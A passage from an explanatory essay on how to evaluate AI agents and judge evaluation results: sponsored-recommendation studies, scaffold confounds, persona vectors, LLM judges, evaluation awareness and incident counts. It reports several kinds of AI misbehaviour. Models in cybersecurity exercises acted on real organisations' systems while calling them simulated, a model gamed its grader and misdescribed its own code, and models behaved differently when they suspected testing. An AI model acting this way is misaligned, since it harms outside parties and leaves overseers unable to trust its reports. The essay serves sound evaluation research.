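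An experiment with real models produced something close to the interaction pattern. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, gave twelve models the role of a booking assistant on a travel site with sponsoring airlines. The assistant could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Each model made 100 recommendations per condition, and the sponsored share ranged from 17% to 81%. The researchers then added short requests to the user's message. Two models responded very differently:

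| Model | No added request | "Act as my independent travel advisor" | Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 4% | 0% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 45% | 46% | 1% |

Changing the role nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations from the Qwen model and did nothing to the Gemma model.

The scoring method has to stay fixed too. Language models classified the recommendations, and on the same 1,000 replies, one judge put the sponsored share at 47% and another put it at 71%. A researcher who used different judges for different models could mistake that gap for a difference between the models.

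### When persistence misleads

The Gemma model would fail a diagnosis based on the travel-advisor request alone. Its behaviour persisted when the role changed, which by the rule makes it foundational, yet asking for a table reduced it to 1%. The role change was just too weak. (The table request also tells the model to pick the cheapest flight, so it shows that a user can override the behaviour, and says less about what caused it.)

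Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, the study that Maier and colleagues were reproducing, met the same difficulty with 23 models. Two rewordings of the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference to the average rate of sponsored recommendations. Stronger instructions, to serve only the customer, only the company or both equally, changed most models' choices a great deal. Unexpectedly, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended sponsored flights more often under almost all of these instructions, often more than 90% of the time even when told to put the customer first. How much a researcher can learn from a behaviour's persistence therefore depends on how strong the attempted changes were. It helps to include one change that should alter the behaviour if anything does, such as an outright ban on sponsored items.

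How strong a change appears also depends on the task. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) told agents to adopt identities unrelated to their tasks. When DeepSeek-V3 took the role of someone from Africa, its win rate in a card game fell from 71% to 45%, while its score in a shopping task barely moved (57.0 to 57.7). From the shopping results alone, a researcher would conclude that roles don't affect this model's performance. The comparison runs had no assigned identity, so part of the drop may come from being given any role. A neutral role would have been a better control.

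Another mistake is to attribute a behaviour to several models when it comes from the scaffold they share. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models each attempted 15 customer-service tasks in each of four scaffolds. All three did worst in the same scaffold, so a test that used only that one would have made them all look weak. Moving GPT-4o out of it raised its success rate by 27 percentage points, though that is only four more of the 15 tasks.

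Public leaderboards make this mistake easy. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software faults, treating each agent's ability as a sum:

ability = model's contribution + scaffold's contribution + contribution of the particular pair

Across all the runs, models accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 38% and particular pairings of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate their effects. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds did cross, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. These estimates are also imprecise, and the plausible range for scaffolds is 2 to 39%. The pairing mattered in some cases, such as one company's scaffold that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result and GPT-4o one of its worst.

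Shares of variation measured for one property may not hold for another. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 36% of the variation in the originality of models' answers to the prompt, but 4% of the variation in their fluency. The shares also depend on what the researcher chose to compare. If a study compared ten nearly identical models, almost any behaviour would seem to come from the scaffold.

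Finally, a pattern can persist because of the task itself. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave an agent a written description of a consumer and had it shop on that consumer's behalf. From the conversation alone, a seller could infer how much the consumer was willing to pay, almost dollar for dollar. Rewriting the description and the instructions made hardly any difference. By the rule, this is a foundational fault, but Alavi and Nozari argue that the leak comes from delegation itself, because an agent that speaks convincingly for a wealthy customer sounds like one. A different model might have the same problem, so they propose changing the design of the system, although this would make the agent somewhat less able to personalise its purchases.

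### When a shift misleads

A behaviour that changes with the prompt may still come from training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often in its metaphors. Responses from "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose, made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. Someone applying the diagnostic rule would attribute the habit to the role.

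That diagnosis was only partly right. While training the Nerdy personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given higher rewards to answers that mentioned such creatures. During that training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's programming agent to suppress mentions of the creatures.

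This last step shows that a remedy doesn't have to act on the source of a behaviour. Zhang and colleagues want developers to identify the source before they intervene, and warn that behaviour can look compliant while its cause remains. The warning is fair, because an instruction works only where someone has included it. But a school that can't retrain a model has good reason to ask for a price table, wherever the preference for sponsored items comes from. A crossed experiment is useful even if the theory behind it is wrong, because each combination tests a possible remedy.

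A shift in behaviour also doesn't show why the change worked. OpenAI's alignment researchers discuss a model that starts writing code in a certain style after learning that its grader rewards it. The model may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that the user wants that style, or the training may simply have brought the style to mind. The researchers separate these explanations by making what the grader rewards the opposite of what another authority wants. For the school's agent, the words "the school's buyer" might work because the agent now serves the school, or because they remind it of tight budgets. To tell the two apart, a manager could say that cost doesn't matter but that she wants nothing sponsored.

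The scheme is weakest on training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Zhang and colleagues place this method mainly in the modulating layer, beside the safety filters that companies add at deployment. But the adjusted parameters stay the same whatever role the agent has, so by their own rule, the results would often count as foundational. Their list of foundational components also includes regularities learned in training.

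One defence of their choice is that such training affects which abilities a model uses and adds few new ones. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) offers some support. It swapped the instruction data used in later training between models and found that the models mostly kept the cognitive biases from their original training on large amounts of text. But it tested older models and a different kind of later training, and the goblins show that a reward can create a habit that outlasts the role it was meant for. It seems better to separate three sources: original training, later training, and the setting in which the agent works. Where a developer has released versions of the model from before and after later training, researchers can distinguish the first two sources by running both versions with the same instructions.

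Memory is similarly hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues count the context window, the text a model can read at once, as foundational memory, but count context length and memory scaffolds as modulating resources. The school agent's notes file could go in either layer. As with the agent's boundary, a researcher should state which layer they chose and report which component changed.

### Evidence from inside the model

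Where researchers have access to a model's activations, they can check a behavioural diagnosis with a *persona vector*, a direction in those activations that corresponds to a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model answers the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. The vector is then

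v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To extract a vector for altruism, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) had another model score every answer from 0 to 100 and kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less. Lu and colleagues used a similar method to build their measure of how far a model drifts from the assistant character.

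Researchers can monitor a trait by measuring how far the model's activations lie in the direction of the trait's vector, or *steer* the model by adding or subtracting the vector while the model runs. Steering gives better evidence about causes. Suppose model A picks sponsored items 60% and 58% of the time in the two roles, and a researcher suspects that the cause is a general deference to sellers. The researcher subtracts the vector for that trait and reruns the orders. If the rate falls to 20%, and subtracting a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the result supports the suspicion. If the rate stays near 60%, model A may just be choosing the first product on the page, where sponsored items usually appear. The researcher could test that by shuffling the products.

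Persona vectors can also show that a fault is broader than it looks. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a model that developers trained on the narrow task of deleting files. The model then gave malicious answers to general questions, because the training had moved its activations along a direction associated with "evil". Adding that direction to a model induced malicious behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. Testing only file deletion would have suggested that the fault and its remedy were limited to that task.

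The largest survey of these vectors so far, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), suggests why the same role can affect two models differently. It covered 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A trait counted as natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. It was steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10, and intractable if steering did little or the method produced no usable vector. Sycophancy was steerable in both models. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. A role prompt would probably bring out more of these traits in Qwen3-8B, although the study did not test that.

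All nine traits related to agents' work, such as being resourceful and ethical, came out as natural in both models. This is weak evidence about agents, because the models only answered questions, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a scaffold changes a model's inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. In addition, gpt-oss-20b scored the answers, including its own. Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with another judge's on three traits and found similar patterns.

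A persona vector alone doesn't show which layer a behaviour comes from, because role prompts and training both change activations. The researcher still has to compare activations with and without the role. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from versions of a model saved at successive stages of training to find out when a trait arose. The method only works once a model can write fluently, so a trait may exist before the method can detect it.

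### Agents as stand-ins for people

Researchers sometimes replace human subjects with agents, which are cheaper and don't get tired. A marketplace might test a new page on a thousand simulated office managers before showing it to real ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the validity of this substitution depends on the model, the task and the layer involved. To study a simple rule of thumb, it may be enough for the model to process the information in a similar way to people. To study incentives, social pressure or the range of opinion in a group, the agents' roles and circumstances must also match people's. A model may reproduce a common reasoning bias well but still produce a simulated population that is far too uniform.

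Agents that resemble people in one respect may not be good substitutes for them. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by agents built on five models with data on real consumers. Both agents and people were less likely to inspect products lower down the list. But the agents inspected more products overall and, unlike people, were least likely to inspect those in the middle of the list. A marketplace that used the agents to decide where to put a new product could therefore avoid the middle unnecessarily.

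More reasoning reduced the penalty for middle products in every model that had one. By the rule, this suggests that the difference comes from the modulating layer, so a researcher could try to make the agents more like people by changing the reasoning setting. The same change might make the agents less like people in other ways, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparison with human data for each behaviour of interest.

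Matching averages isn't enough either. Suppose 40% of real managers always choose the sponsored glue and 60% never do, while every simulated manager has a 40% chance of choosing it on each order. Both groups choose it in 40% of orders on average. But over ten orders, more than 99% of the simulated managers would choose it at least once (1 − 0.6¹⁰), compared with 40% of the real ones. A marketplace that used the simulation to estimate how many schools its advertising could reach would get more than twice the true number.

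## Judging how far a result can be trusted

Suppose the company that sells the school's agent reports that the agent was honest with suppliers in 98% of test orders, and suggests that the office manager stop approving each payment. She has not seen the tests. She needs to know what the company counted as honesty, who counted it, and whether the agent acts the same way on real orders. She also needs to ask whether honesty towards suppliers is very relevant to her decision.

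### Asking the agent about itself

The easiest way to get such a figure is to give the agent a questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' questionnaire answers match their behaviour. Twelve models filled in two standard questionnaires, one on five broad personality traits and one on self-control. They then did tasks that psychologists use to study risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and conformity. In the conformity task, a model answered a moral dilemma, saw it again alongside a user's opposing opinion, and either kept its answer or switched.

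Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that studies of people predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. One large model, Qwen3-235B, did clearly better than chance. Telling models to be agreeable strongly changed their questionnaire answers but had little or no effect on how often they gave in to the user.

Questionnaires may still be useful despite these results. Some of the analysis compared repeated runs of the same model, whose answers may vary too little to predict anything. The models are also old, and they answered isolated questions rather than working as agents. But a company that relies on a questionnaire needs evidence that the answers predict conduct, and this study found very little such evidence.

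Other tests borrowed from psychology have the same problem. Psychologists trust a test because years of research have linked people's scores to their behaviour, but none of that research was about language models. Brennan and Cheong add that models' answers to personality questionnaires form different patterns from people's and shift when the wording changes slightly.

A borrowed test can also measure something different from the original. The usual human test of implicit bias measures how quickly people sort words. In Han and colleagues' version, a model pairs names with words such as "good" and "bad", so the test measures choices instead of speed. Their honesty task measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An agent could score perfectly on that task and still lie to the clerk that a rival offers free delivery in order to get a discount.

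Researchers can check a test by trying it on an agent that they have deliberately given the property it is meant to detect. Anthropic did this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which included a simulation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, which could have meant only that the simulation was unable to provoke one. But a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, so the test can detect the behaviour in at least one model that has it. The company selling the school's agent could similarly tell one copy to lie for discounts. If that copy also scored 98% for honesty, the test could not be relied on to detect dishonesty.

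### Who did the scoring

Nobody has time to read thousands of emails, so a language model usually scores them. Suppose a person and a model judge read the same 100 emails:

| | Judge: false claim | Judge: honest |
|---|---|---|
| Person: false claim | 4 | 6 |
| Person: honest | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 90 emails, but so would a judge that called every email honest. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

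kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person flags 10% of the emails and the judge flags 8%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.836. They actually agree on 90% of the emails, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

If the person's labels are right, the judge caught 40% of the false claims and wrongly flagged about 4% of the honest emails. These errors also make differences between conditions look smaller. If the chance of a discount raises the true rate of false claims by 20 percentage points, the judge's measured rate rises by only about 7 points (20 × (0.40 − 0.04)).

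That calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, but an agent's own reasoning can sway the judge. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 acted on real systems while writing that they were simulated. The monitor, itself a language model, accepted this account and flagged only about 1% of the actions, compared with about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have detected nothing if the agent had not written about the harm it had caused. It seems best to score trajectories both with and without the reasoning, and to have a person read those where the scores differ.

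People can be misled too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post about Anthropic's model, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

Even if judges identify cheating without error, evaluators need a rule for how it counts towards the score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those attempts. When a score varies this much with the rule used, a report should give the score under each reasonable rule.

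### Whether the agent can tell

*Evaluation awareness* can mean an agent's ability to tell when it is being tested, or its belief that it is being tested. To measure the ability, Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use (*Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, 2025). They used AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

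Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 mostly newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use than the others, so a different mix of transcripts could change which model appears most aware.

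Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Counting only spontaneous remarks can underestimate what models notice. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), six models' activations could be used to tell test prompts from real ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to tests gave no written sign that it had noticed.

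None of this shows whether awareness of being tested changes what an agent does. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity linked a concrete choice to treating the situation as a test, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

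In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect agents to behave better when they suspect a test.

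Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The school's agent might likewise guess that a test is about bargaining and push the clerk harder than it would on a real order. Part of the gap between test and real behaviour could also arise because the real decisions were easier, since it is difficult to match them to test decisions.

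A small experiment by peralice seems to contradict this. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The test used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. The line mentions behaviour, so it may have worked by hinting at the test's purpose, in which case the two findings agree.

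### Mistaking the real world for a test

An agent can also treat a real situation as a test. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to real organisations' systems.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have done this because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's statements alone.

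To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the record after editing what they could see. Given stronger signs that its surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model discounted evidence that would have given it a reason to stop.

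Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but mistakenly treated the exercise as permission to act there. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this, the model went ahead much less often. Researchers should therefore vary the signs that a situation is real separately from the signs that an action is permitted.

An internal research model eventually identified its surroundings as real and stopped, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

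Anthropic then built a simulation of the problem. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because the software running the simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The simulation also can't show how the newer models would act in the same situation in the real world, because whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

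Similarly, in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models have behaved better in tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognise the tests, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports.

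### Laboratory tests and records of real use

In a laboratory, a researcher can create rare situations, change one thing at a time and know which statements are true. Records of real use show what agents do when the consequences are real, and how often each situation arises. But the researcher has no control over who uses the agent or for what, and often can't tell whether the agent was honest. If the school's agent tells a real clerk that a rival delivers free, somebody has to check whether the rival offered free delivery on that date.

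Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many opportunities there were for an incident. Pan and colleagues advise using incident reports to classify causes, but not to estimate rates unless the system's usage was also recorded. Even the number of uses can mislead. Suppose nobody finds a lie in 1,000 real orders, but a lie would have saved money in only 20 of them. After n independent opportunities without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Here that is 3/20, so the system could still be lying in about 15% of the orders where a lie would save money.

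A count of incidents also depends on how they were searched for. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing. Automated checks selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to read, and the search found no further cases of similar severity. Claude could read far more transcripts than people could, but the result still depends on a model's judgement.

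Researchers can also combine the two sources by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having a new model write its own. This keeps the user's request realistic, but it doesn't remove every trace of the original model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages and still detected differences that depended on which model had taken part in the original conversation. With agents, the original agent's actions would also have shaped the situation in which the new one has to act.

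### Whether the result supports the decision

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning conduct or aims their developers did not intend. In October, METR staff assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

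How long a low estimate of risk remains useful depends partly on why it is low. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the estimate no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, even if the new model behaves exactly the same way.

Sometimes a test is too weak to support the decision based on it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response was to accept failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now believes that leaving out the training was a mistake. The tests had failed to distinguish the two versions, but that did not show they were equally safe.

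OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Hsu and Arnesen found that agents can do worse in tests than in use, so the model might have behaved acceptably if released. I still think a bad result is usually a better reason to delay a release than a good result is to go ahead. A bad result shows that the model can behave that way, but a good result doesn't show how it would behave in situations the test didn't cover. A company can also reverse a delay more easily than it can undo harm.

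An agent can be honest with every supplier and still order the wrong glue. Before the manager stops approving payments, she needs to know how often the agent tries to make a bad purchase and how often her approval prevents one. Suppose the company finds no bad purchases in 400 varied test orders without the approval step. The true rate could still be about 3/400, or 0.75%. At eight orders a term, that would mean one bad purchase in about 17 terms, which she might accept. For a company whose agents place 100,000 orders, the same rate would mean 750 bad purchases, so a test that is sufficient for her might not be sufficient for the company.

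### Why results expire

If the company changes the model or scaffold, or adds a tool for requesting refunds, the old tests can't show how the agent will behave. Pan and colleagues apply this to systems that change themselves, treating each update the system keeps as a new version that needs checking. Retesting the school's agent after each new line in its notes would be excessive, but the company could regularly rerun a fixed set of orders with the agent's current notes.

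General findings about models also go out of date. In an earlier post, peralice wrote that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested. Four days later, Fable 5.2 became an exception. Scoring methods can become outdated too. Li and colleagues found that questions that were good at revealing one model's evaluation awareness could work hardly better than chance on another, so a method that worked on an older agent needs to be checked again on a newer one.

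### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator needs the exact version of the model that customers will use, as well as a version without safeguards to find out what the model does when they fail. Written reasoning helps to explain an action, and complete trajectories let the evaluator check that explanation. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a set of questions. METR needed OpenAI's approval for what it published.

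For the October review of misalignment risk, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but could not rerun the tests behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions. METR had much more access when it examined the risks from AI systems that do AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

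Readers may be unable to check an evaluator's conclusions even when the evaluator had access to the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help its competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and described the kind of evidence that was missing. This disclosure is a useful minimum because it lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

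### A checklist for the 98%

The manager could put these questions to the company:

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| What counted as honest? | The agent's emails contained no false claims and left the clerk with no false impression |
| Did the agent have a reason to lie? | Yes, a false claim would have earned a discount in half the orders, and the report gives those results separately |
| Would the test catch a liar? | Yes, a copy with instructions to lie scored far lower |
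| Who scored the emails? | A model judge, with a person checking a random sample and reporting both missed lies and false alarms |
| Did the agent treat it as a test? | The report compares results with and without signs of a test, and with different stated purposes |
| What happens on real orders? | The report gives the number of lies found and the number of orders in which a lie would have paid |
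| Which agent was it? | The version now on sale, with the same scaffold, tools and kind of notes |
| Who else has checked? | An outside evaluator who could rerun the tests and publish the result without the company's approval |
| What decision does it support? | Letting the agent write to suppliers unsupervised, but not letting it pay |
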